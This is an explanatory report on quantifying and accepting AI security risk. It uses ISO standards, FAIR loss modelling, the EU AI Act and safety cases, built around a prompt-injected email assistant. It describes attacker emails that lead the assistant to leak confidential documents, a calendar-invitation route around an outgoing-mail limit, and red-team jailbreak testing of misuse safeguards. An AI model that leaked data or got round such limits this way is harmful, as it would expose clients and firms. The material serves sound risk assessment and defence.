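Cox also objected that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which he called range compression. In the firm's table, chances of 14% and 46% both score 12. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A related problem is that an uncertain consequence can't be objectively assigned a single severity level. "A confidential document" could be last year's seating plan or a document about next month's merger, so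 rating the severity as level 4 requires guessing which one the attacker would get.

Defenders of matrices can reply that Cox judges them as measuring instruments, when they are mainly used for triage. A firm with 200 findings needs to know which ten to look at this week and can tolerate some errors in the order. Filling in a matrix also makes engineers and managers discuss what "major" means. Nagaraja and Bahsi divided their work in roughly this way, using likelihood times impact in a companion study to prioritize risk scenarios for their healthcare assistant, then a different method to compare defences.

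This is a good defence of using a matrix to choose which findings deserve a fuller analysis, but not of using one to accept a risk, because the person accepting it needs to know what each treatment would achieve. On the firm's grid, cutting the yearly chance of a leak from 45% to 15% would leave the score at 12, while cutting it from 51% to 49% would lower the rating from high to medium. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, rather than banning them.

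### Four treatments for the email assistant

ISO 31000 lists seven treatment options, which people often shorten to four: avoid, reduce, share and retain. Reducing covers three of the seven: removing the source of the risk, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences. The remaining option is taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, which ISO/IEC 27005 excludes from information security.

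| Treatment | What the firm could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Refuse the assistant | No risk from this assistant, though staff might turn to unapproved ones |
| Reduce | Have a person confirm outside messages, or keep the most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach | Messages that someone wrongly confirms, and documents in the other folders |
| Share | Buy insurance, or negotiate a contract in which the vendor pays part of the loss | The same chance of a leak, any loss above the agreed limit, and harm to clients |
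| Retain | Release the assistant as it is, after an informed decision | The whole risk |

The firm can combine these. It might block the sensitive folders, require confirmation and insure against part of what is left.

Confirmation lowers the likelihood only as long as staff notice that something is wrong, and a skilled attacker can make that harder. Blocking folders limits the consequences however good the email is, provided that the block works outside the model. Since one refined email already succeeds 60% of the time, the firm has reason to prefer blocking, or at least not to depend on confirmation alone. However, blocking makes the assistant less useful for the people who work with the documents in those folders.

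In ISO 31000, risk treatment is a loop. The firm selects and implements an option, assesses how well it works, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it further if it isn't. So the red team has to test again with confirmation switched on. Replaying the old email would not be enough, because the team had no reason to deceive a human reviewer when it wrote that email and needs time to adapt it.

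Sharing is the easiest risk treatment to overestimate. ISO/IEC 27005 defines it as an agreed distribution of risk with other parties and notes that its extent can depend on the reliability and clarity of the arrangement. Law can also limit or prohibit it. If a merger plan leaks, an insurer can pay for the investigation and the lawyers but can't restore the plan's confidentiality.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 defines risk retention as "temporary acceptance" of a possible loss or gain, adding the word "temporary" to an older ISO definition. A manager who accepts the assistant's risk with no end date therefore goes beyond what the standard describes. If no treatment reduces a risk enough, ISO advises recording it and keeping it under review.

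### Who approves the plan and accepts what remains

ISO 31000 recommends that top management identify risk owners. ISO/IEC 27001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023) reprints without changes, makes this a requirement. Under clause 6.1.3 f), the organisation must "obtain risk owners' approval" of the treatment plan and their acceptance of the residual risks. A firm that leaves this out can't claim to conform to the standard.

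The AI standard words the same duty differently. ISO/IEC 42001, reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2024), has "the designated management" approve the plan and accept the residual AI risks. That could be a risk owner or a committee. A firm that follows both standards should make sure a committee's approval doesn't replace the risk owner's.

| Standard | Type | Provision on approval and acceptance |
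|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000:2018 | Guidance for any risk | Clause 5.4.3 on naming risk owners; clause 6.5.1 on deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Requirements for information security | Clause 6.1.3 f): risk owners approve the plan and accept the residual risks |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2022 | Guidance for information security | Clause 8.6.2 on approval by risk owners; clause 8.6.3 on accepting residual risks |
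| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements for AI management | Clause 6.1.3: designated management approves the plan and the acceptance of residual risks |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance for AI risk | No requirement of its own; it adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI |

These are the current editions, although ISO/IEC registered a preliminary project to revise 27005 in July 2026. According to PECB, a training and certification company, the 2022 edition of 27005 dropped risk acceptance as a separate stage and made it a decision within treatment. That fits the loop better, because the owner judges the treatment plan and the residual risk together. An amendment to 27001, also included in a reprint from the Bureau of Indian Standards, adds only references to climate change and does not change clause 6.1.3.

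The two standards also differ on what assessors must analyse. ISO/IEC 27001 requires them to assess the realistic likelihood of each risk, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires this only "where applicable". ISO/IEC 42001 is broader on consequences, covering harm to individuals and societies as well as to the organisation, and its clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment for individuals and societies. If the assistant leaks a client's medical file, the client suffers most of the harm, and a calculation limited to the firm's losses would miss it. The firm's management still accepts the risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the client's consent.

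For the email assistant, the senior manager can sign if they can in practice delay the release, pay for safeguards or switch the assistant off. The head of the red team can't sign, because finding a risk doesn't give them the authority to accept it. A project leader whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice, even if they have the formal authority. ISO/IEC 27001's reference controls include separating conflicting duties, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone else.

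After sign-off, the organisation must still reassess its risks at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur, under clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001. A new model version would often count as a significant change, and the final residual risk statement should name such triggers.

US federal agencies make this decision for a whole system instead of a single risk. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, revision 2, 2018), the decision belongs to an authorizing official, a senior official or executive who takes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk. Only government personnel can hold the role. The official receives a package that includes the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses, and can authorize the system, with or without conditions,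 or refuse. A representative can do much of the preparation, but the official can't delegate the decision or the signature.

This arrangement has an advantage over having owners accept risks one at a time, because ten owners could each accept a tolerable risk without anyone checking whether the ten together are tolerable. Under ISO 31000, organisations should consider how risks combine when they set risk criteria, but no one person has to answer for the total. The email firm's choice between full release, release with limits and refusal resembles a federal authorization, so its manager should see the assistant's other risks alongside this one.

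### When the vendor leaves the risk with its customer

The firm's vendor may not guarantee that the assistant is secure. Anthropic, for example, reportedly replied that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is "not a security guarantee". Such a reply doesn't share the risk in ISO's sense, because sharing requires an agreement about who bears which losses. Unless the contract or the law gives the firm a claim against the vendor, the firm retains the loss. If nobody at the firm noticed this, the firm has retained the loss without the informed decision that ISO's definition of acceptance requires.

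Vendors can reasonably defend this position because they don't know which documents a customer will connect, who wants to steal them, or whether staff will check outgoing messages. But only the vendor can retrain the model. It may also see attacks on many customers, and its changes to the model can make a customer's test results out of date. It makes sense for each side to answer for what it controls, though a small customer may have little power to negotiate that.

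Under ISO/IEC 27001, the customer's responsibility extends to the vendor's product. Clause 8.1 requires the customer to ensure that relevant products and services from outside are controlled. The reference controls include agreeing security requirements with each supplier and monitoring changes to the supplier's services. The customer may leave out a reference control but has to justify this in writing.

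The firm can ask the vendor for its test conditions and results per scenario, permission to run its own red team, notice before a model change, and compensation if the vendor knew about a flaw and didn't fix it. If the vendor refuses all of these, the firm can still restrict folder access, require human confirmation, or decide not to buy.

Under NIST's framework, an agency that adopts another organisation's system can issue an "authorization to use", which relies on the existing authorization package instead of repeating the whole assessment. The agency's own authorizing official still has to review the package and accept the risk of using the system. A company can use a vendor's red-team report in the same way to reduce its own testing, but someone at the company has to decide whether the report's threat model resembles the company's own.

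### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

EU law requires the residual risk of some AI systems to be acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems (those who develop them or market them under their own name) to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Their measures must leave residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A limit on ASR@k could serve as such a threshold where an attack threatens something the Act protects.

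Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would not normally apply to the email assistant, because office email is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and a leaked merger plan is a commercial loss. The list does include filtering job applications, so a firm that told its recruiters to use a general assistant for that purpose could take on a provider's duties itself.

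The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For those built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the rules were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

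The risk management standard is among those still unfinished. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for these standards, sent out their draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), for comment in May 2026. The German listing, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives a public comment period from 11 September to 11 November. Providers who follow the draft are not presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, because that presumption applies only to harmonised standards, which are those the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

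The final text may not reflect all the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that allows AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, in which case comments are deferred to the next version.

The draft's title resembles those of the ISO standards, but the draft deals with the risks a provider's system poses to other people. Its scope expressly excludes managing risks faced by organisations, which are the subject of ISO 31000. A provider could therefore judge its own commercial risk acceptable under ISO 31000 and still fail to comply with Article 9.

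The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for accepting risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and neither do the ISO standards. Those standards set out who owns a risk, the order of steps for dealing with it and whose approval to record. The email firm can follow all of them and still has to work out for itself how likely a leak is, how much it would cost and how much of that risk to accept.

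## Estimating losses with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating how often a leak would happen and what it would cost, two numbers that ISO's process leaves open. It defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", so it gives results as money lost per year or as the chance of losing more than a given sum. The Open Group, a consortium that sets technology standards, defines the terms in *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* and describes the procedure in *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) is a shorter reference that uses slightly different names.

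### Frequency and magnitude

Loss event frequency is the number of losses a year that the analyst expects a threat to cause. It has two factors:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility.

Threat event frequency is how often attackers act against the asset, whether or not they succeed. Susceptibility is the probability that one of those attempts becomes a loss. (The Open Group's standards mostly call this "vulnerability", a word that ISO uses for a weakness.)

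Loss magnitude is the cost of one loss, and it also has two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event and includes the cost of investigating it. For an AI product from a vendor, the FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* also counts the work of removing a compromised model and integrating another. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as clients leaving or regulators imposing fines, and only some events cause it. Suppose a leaked merger plan costs the firm $200,000 to investigate and contain, and 40% of such leaks also lead to $2 million in claims and lost business. The average loss per leak is $200,000 + 0.4 × $2 million, or $1 million.

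FAIR counts only the organisation's own losses. If the leak ruins a client's merger, the analysis counts only what the firm loses from the client's response. A FAIR analysis therefore can't replace the separate assessment of harm to other people that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

An analyst can break the frequency factors down further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. Susceptibility is the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, with both measured as percentiles of the attacker population. In the FAIR Institute's example, a defence rated between 70% and 90% stops all attackers below that range and none above it. This does not fit a language model well, because the same attack on the same defence can succeed in one run and fail in another. The firm's refined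 email failed in 8 of 20 runs.

The Open Group advises analysts to estimate the highest-level factors for which they have good data. A red-team result lets the firm estimate susceptibility directly and skip the percentiles.

### Where an attack success rate fits

An attack success rate can serve as susceptibility only if it matches the threat events in the forecast. If the forecast counts campaigns, the rate has to be the share of campaigns by the same kind of attacker that cause the loss. The Open Group recommends separate scenarios for attackers whose capabilities differ greatly, so the firm's assessors make two.

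Opportunistic outsiders send emails that they haven't refined against the assistant. The assessors assume that 15% of these campaigns succeed, which is the share of scenarios that worked at least once in the red team's first test. Targeted attackers have an email as good as the one the expert testers developed, which works 60% of the time. They send it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%.

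A red-team success becomes a loss only if an outsider reads the document. The team had switched off the firm's checks on outgoing mail so that it could see every document the assistant would send. In normal use, those checks or a quick response by staff may stop a document before that happens. The assessors estimate that 20% of opportunistic leaks and 50% of targeted ones get past both. The second figure is higher because someone targeting the firm will have planned for the checks. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

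| | Opportunistic | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 20 | 0.5 |
| Campaigns in which the assistant sends a document | 15% | Nearly 100% |
| Share of those not stopped later | 20% | 50% |
| Losses a year | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Expected loss a year | $24,000 | $250,000 |

The total estimated loss is $274,000 a year. The red team supplied only the second row. Multiplying the second and third rows gives what FAIR calls susceptibility, which is 3% for opportunistic campaigns and 50% for targeted ones.

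The second row needs a success rate per campaign, which is easy to confuse with the red team's rate of 3.0% per email. Entering 3.0% there would cut the opportunistic loss from $24,000 to $4,800. Treating every email as a threat event would overstate the loss, because most of the successes are repeated leaks of the same document in the same campaign, and the firm can lose a secret only once. Twenty campaigns of 20 emails are 400 emails, so a 3.0% rate would give 12 successes and a loss of $96,000.

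Another mistake, already seen in the risk matrix, is to read an attack success rate as a yearly probability. If targeted attacks cause an average of 0.25 losses a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Opportunistic attacks have a much lower success rate, but there are so many more of them that the chance is 45%.

### What each treatment would achieve

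If a new model halves both attack success rates, the opportunistic loss falls to $12,000. But the targeted loss barely changes, because ten tries at 30% still have a 97% chance of at least one success. The total falls by 7%, to about $255,000.

Suppose the firm instead keeps the old model and limits outgoing mail, for example by letting the assistant send attachments only to approved addresses. If a tenth as many attacks get through, the total falls to $27,400, and the yearly chance of a targeted loss drops from 22% to 2.5%.

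The weak result for the new model depends on the ten tries being independent. If they all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because the mail filter either recognises the email or doesn't, a targeted campaign succeeds 60% of the time with the old model and 30% with the new one. Switching to the new model would then cut the total loss from $174,000 to $87,000 and look well worthwhile. The outgoing-mail limit cuts the loss tenfold in either case, so the firm can choose it without knowing whether the tries are independent.

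The Open Group has two labels for risks whose low loss frequency could mislead a decision-maker. A risk is "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare. The targeted scenario is close to this before treatment, since almost every campaign gets the assistant to send a document. A risk is "fragile" if attacks are common and a single control keeps losses low. With the limit in place, low losses in the opportunistic scenario depend heavily on the list of approved addresses, and an administrator who adds a careless exception could restore much of the original risk.

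### Ranges, simulation and the loss exceedance curve

The least certain input is the 0.5 targeted campaigns a year, for which the firm has no records. FAIR analysts usually enter a range instead of a single value. The Open Group asks for a range that the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

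Most people make such ranges too narrow, so the standard includes a calibration exercise. The analyst starts with an absurdly wide range and narrows it, then imagines a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range. The other pays $1,000 if a spinning wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

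The firm's assessors estimate 0.1 to 2 targeted campaigns a year. The yearly chance of a targeted loss is then between 5% and 63% without the outgoing-mail limit, and between 0.5% and 9.5% with it. Both ranges depend on the same unknown frequency, so their overlap isn't a reason to doubt the limit. The limit prevents nine in ten losses at any frequency.

The range is hard to check against experience. A rate of one campaign in ten years and a rate of two a year can both produce a year with no campaigns, so the analyst might wait many years to find out whether the true rate fell within the range.

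To combine several ranges, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A program simulates one year thousands of times:

1. It draws a value for each input from that input's range.
2. It draws a number of losses for the year, given the frequency.
3. It draws a cost for each loss and adds them up.

The loss exceedance curve shows the share of simulated years in which losses exceeded each amount. A reader can work out a few points on the curve by hand from the firm's single values.

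| Loss in a year | No treatment | Success rates halved | Outgoing mail limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 57% | 42% | 8% |
| More than $100,000 | 24% | 22% | 2.5% |
| $1 million or more | 22% | 22% | 2.5% |
| $2 million or more | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.03% |

A manager who budgeted the expected loss of $274,000 for each year would nearly always have far too much or far too little. Without treatment, the firm loses nothing in 43% of years, at least $1 million in 22%, and either $40,000 or $80,000 in most of the others.

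Entering a range can also change the average. If the assessors treat 0.1 to 2 as the 90% range of a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long right-hand side, the median is 0.45 campaigns a year but the mean is 0.68. The expected targeted loss rises from $250,000 to about $340,000, because the high frequencies raise the mean more than the low ones reduce it. The Open Group warns that a result can't be more precise than its inputs, so the assessors should tell the manager "roughly $300,000", not "$274,000".

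### FAIR applied to AI systems

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapts the method to generative AI in five steps. The analyst identifies the kind of AI risk (such as staff using unapproved tools), defines scenarios, quantifies them, ranks the treatments and presents the comparison to a decision-maker. In its sample result, there is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, costing $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000, the same as in the email firm's targeted scenario. But the curve matters more than the average, because a company that could survive losing $1 million but not $5 million should treat the two scenarios very differently.

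The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* shows how easy it is to mix up units of time. It describes an agent that scans 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. If an attack succeeds once in every 200 scans, the agent will send 2.5 bad emails a day, but the post gives 2.5 a week. At the post's cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per bad email, the yearly loss would be $46 million to $228 million, while the post gives $6 million to $12 million. The post also includes the attack's success rate in threat event frequency, so an analyst who then multiplied by susceptibility would count the same success twice.

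The post also assumes that having a person press "send" reduces susceptibility to near zero for the worst emails. That is hard to reconcile with the test of Claude Code's permission requests, in which few people refused the dangerous command.

The post's advice on design is better. It recommends Meta's rule that an agent should not, in a single session, combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. The email assistant does all three. The post estimates that such an agent's susceptibility to targeted prompt injection is close to 100% without human approval or some other check, which agrees with the firm's estimate for a ten-email campaign before the later checks.

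In the FAIR Institute's *In Case You Missed It*, a summary of a panel discussion, security specialists recommend placing fixed technical limits on AI agents, such as blocking their access to the public internet. They argue that one unpredictable system can't be relied on to contain another. This is a reason to prefer the outgoing-mail limit to a second AI model that looks for suspicious messages.

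Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, builds on FAIR to cover data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and security together, since one incident can have legal, operational and financial effects. Harm to people's rights is hard to price, so he suggests predicting how data protection authorities would punish it. This gives the company a usable number, but the fine may bear little relation to the harm.

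Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the amount that a firm's losses will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. For the email firm, the 95% value at risk is about $1.1 million a year without treatment and $40,000 with the outgoing-mail limit. The second figure can make the risk look solved because it leaves out the remaining 2.5% chance of losing $1 million. A 95% value at risk does not reflect losses that happen in fewer than 5% of years.

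### SaferAI's risk models

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a method with a similar structure for a much larger question, the damage that attackers could do with AI's help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. They break the probability of success into the stages of an attack, then multiply by the damage. The method has six steps:

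1. Choose representative scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate those parameters for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, which so far means benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each parameter changes as the models improve. (The difference from step 3 is the uplift, which some safety cases also use.)
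6. Combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step depends on expert judgement. The researchers show an expert a benchmark task and ask what the parameter would be if this were the hardest task an attacker's model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for tasks at about five levels of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised figures. This procedure is the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

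One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also had a language model play five security specialists with different backgrounds and averaged its answers. The model's answers closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups, but this doesn't show which group was right.

Murray and colleagues tested their human review by sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, and the researchers conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The result is good evidence that this expert was reading critically, but it is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors. Nor does it show that the other nine estimates were right, since a reviewer who shares the researchers' mistaken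 beliefs would approve estimates based on them.

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. It advises validating its figures further before using them directly for decisions, because using language models as estimators is still experimental. For now, the risk models are more useful for finding which stage of an attack matters most and where the experts disagree.

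Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to red-team results as inputs because red teaming is expensive and its results apply to one model and go out of date quickly. But a firm choosing a particular assistant needs evidence about that assistant, and has to accept that the evidence will soon be outdated.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The Open Group's standards assume that FAIR's factors are independent. That is reasonable for floods, but attackers look for weak defenses, so a change in susceptibility can also change how often they attack and by what route. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own models, which don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

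Cox, the critic of risk matrices, raised this objection in another 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. US agencies used the formula in the title, which is close to FAIR's, to decide which sites to protect. Cox argued that multiplying the factors gives wrong results when they are correlated, and that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of assigning probabilities to attackers' actions.

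When attack frequency and success rate rise together, multiplying their averages underestimates the number of successful attacks. Suppose that in half of all years a working attack on the email assistant is in circulation. In those years, an average of 0.9 campaigns arrive and all of them succeed. In the other years, an average of 0.1 arrive and 10% succeed. The average frequency is 0.5 and the average success rate is 55%, so multiplying them gives 0.275 successful campaigns a year. The true average is 0.455, which is 65% higher, because attackers launch more campaigns when they expect to succeed.

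FAIR's formula would still give the right answer if susceptibility meant the share of actual attacks that succeed, which is 91% here, but a red team can't observe that share. It measures how the assistant responds to the attacks in its test, and the analyst assumes that real attackers will send similar attacks at a rate that doesn't depend on the result.

Defences can also redirect attackers. If one targeted attacker in three got around the outgoing-mail limit by having the assistant put the document's text in a calendar invitation, which the limit doesn't cover, the expected targeted loss would be $100,000 a year instead of $25,000. The limit could also prevent more losses than the calculation shows if it deters attackers. The Open Group counts making a system visibly harder to attack as a deterrent, since many attackers move on to easier targets.

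In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic methods. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough, and that probabilities remain useful alongside models of how attackers make decisions. This view is reasonable because, even if an attack is a deliberate choice for the attacker, the defender is still uncertain about it and has to decide how to spend a limited budget. A defender who refuses to state a probability still makes a judgement in that decision, but one that is harder for others to criticise.

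Brown and Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even a well-calibrated defender can misjudge the risk, because the attacker acts on information that the defender doesn't have. For example, the email firm may be right that 15% of campaigns like those in its test would succeed, but an attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of the assistant sends only an email that works. Brown and Cox recommend defences that perform acceptably across the different probabilities an attacker might be acting on.

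The email firm can still use FAIR despite the objection, but it can't change a control and assume the attack frequency stays fixed. The assessors can estimate both factors again for each treatment, and they can have the red team attack the assistant by any route with the limit in place. They can also extend the limit to every channel the assistant uses, so that its benefit depends less on predicting what attackers will do next. The attack frequency remains a guess, because a red team that discovers the calendar route still can't determine how many criminals will use it.

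### Thin data and heavy tails

Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022), in *MAGIC*, note that the likelihood of a cyber incident is hard to estimate from historical and public data, so methods such as FAIR tend to rely on experts. Their alternative calculates the likelihood from questionnaires about an organisation's staff awareness, security maturity, complexity and attractiveness to attackers. This makes assessments easier to repeat and compare, but someone still has to decide how to convert the answers into a probability.

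Even three years without a targeted loss would barely narrow the email firm's current range for loss frequency. The top of that range is one loss a year (two campaigns, half of them not stopped). At that rate, the chance of three years without a loss is e^(−3), or about 5%, so one loss a year would still be just compatible with the record at the 95% level.

Records also omit incidents that nobody noticed. The Open Group treats an undetected breach as a threat event, which becomes a loss event only when somebody detects it. A firm with poor logs will therefore record fewer losses than one with good logs, and an analyst who relies on those records will rate it as safer.

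Data on the size of losses are no better. According to The Open Group, many organisations don't measure their losses, and those that do often count only the easy items, such as staff hours and replaced equipment. The FAIR Institute's post on agents prices a breach at $150 a record, so 500,000 records cost $75 million. This calculation assumes that every extra record costs the same, and it doesn't help estimate the loss from a leaked merger plan, which is one document.

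Most losses from information systems are small, but a few are enormous, so their distribution has a heavy, or fat, tail. An average hides the large losses. The firm's average of $1 million per leak, as broken down earlier, combines the 60% of leaks that cost $200,000 with the 40% that cost $2.2 million. Using these two amounts instead of the average leaves the expected loss unchanged but raises the estimated yearly chance of losing $2 million or more from 2.6% to about 10%.

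A smoother distribution can change the average as well. Suppose the assessors put the median targeted loss at $1 million, with a 90% range of $50,000 to $20 million, and use a log-normal distribution, which The Open Group suggests for fat tails. The mean is then about $5.2 million, and the expected targeted loss is $1.3 million a year instead of $250,000. About 57% of that comes from the one loss in 20 that exceeds $20 million, so it depends on the shape of the curve beyond the highest figure that anyone was asked to consider. A distribution that stops at $20 million would leave that part out, and FAIR doesn't prescribe either choice.

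SaferAI's models have a related weakness. Their ranges show uncertainty about average values, not the spread of individual outcomes. Murray and colleagues expect this to underestimate total risk where tails are heavy, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

The firm can't put much trust in any single estimate of its yearly loss, whether $274,000 or $1.3 million. The comparison between treatments is more reliable, because the outgoing-mail limit prevents nine losses in ten whatever each one costs. This comparison holds only if the limit stops documents whose loss would be costly as reliably as it stops the rest, which the red team can test by planting both kinds.

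## Arguing from a safety case

The email firm can guess how often it will lose a document because companies have lost documents before. Developers of the most capable AI models also have to judge harms with almost no track record, such as a novice causing mass casualties with a model's help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives no figure for that risk, on the grounds that it can't be based on "solid real-world statistics". A developer can still write down why it believes the risk is low, in enough detail for other people to find any mistakes in its reasoning.

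A safety case sets out those reasons as claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the email firm claims that, with its outgoing-mail limit in place, no outsider can get a confidential document out through the assistant. Its evidence is a test in which the limit blocked every attachment to an unapproved address. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that a document can leave only as an attachment. But a document can also leave in a calendar invitation, which the limit doesn't cover, so the argument fails and the claim is false, although the evidence is still sound.

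*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which limits a case to a specific use and setting. A case for an assistant that only drafts email therefore doesn't cover an assistant that sends it.

Safety cases come from industries that have to judge the risk of rare accidents before they happen. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, names aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and notes that leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies. Britain's railways adopted them in the 1990s. Its armed forces followed in 2002, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the consultancy Risktec's summary of an air accident inquiry.

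*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software can define how much rigour a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough.

### Inability and safeguards

In an inability case, the developer argues that the model would give attackers no meaningful help even with its safeguards off, so jailbreaks wouldn't matter. Barrett and colleagues examine one about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on the narrower claims that the model wouldn't help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence comes from tasks that stand in for steps in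 an attack. If a model fails them even when testers try hard to get its best performance, it probably can't help with a real attack.

Once a model passes such tasks, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. A red team's jailbreaks are evidence about whether the safeguards do this.

Anthropic uses both arguments in its system card for Opus 5. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it argues the model isn't capable enough. For known ones, it assumes the model could help, relies on safeguards, and calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible".

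The inability argument is already hard to make. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as, and sometimes slightly better than, Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic gives only to selected partners. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because Mythos 5 finished a 24-hour protein-design project that an early version of Opus 5 failed to finish in two runs. Three runs are weak evidence of what a model can't do, and better prompting might have changed the result.

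The email firm can't argue that its assistant is unable to send out documents, because the assistant has done so in tests. It could make a similar argument if it removed every means the assistant has of contacting outsiders.

### How long it takes to get past the safeguards

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a five-step procedure for developers who rely on safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies the conclusion.

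*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards the harm. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that block newly found jailbreaks.

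Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards never see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

A red team then tries to get the model to answer those requests. The developer hires contractors for their skill at jailbreaking, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops any who do much worse than the rest. Bounty hunters also take part, and earn money only when they succeed. The contractors own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might not try very hard. Testers can start with the easiest requests, word them however they like, and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold online.

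A grader marks each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). Testers see the mark and can try again. A real attacker needs answers in a particular order and has nobody to mark them, so the test is deliberately easier than the real task.

The result is an effort curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

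The developer tests account bans separately, because a banned tester produces no data. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells testers when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts make an allowance for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester spends ten hours on jailbreaks and triggers three bans, and each new account takes four hours, the curve shows 22 hours.

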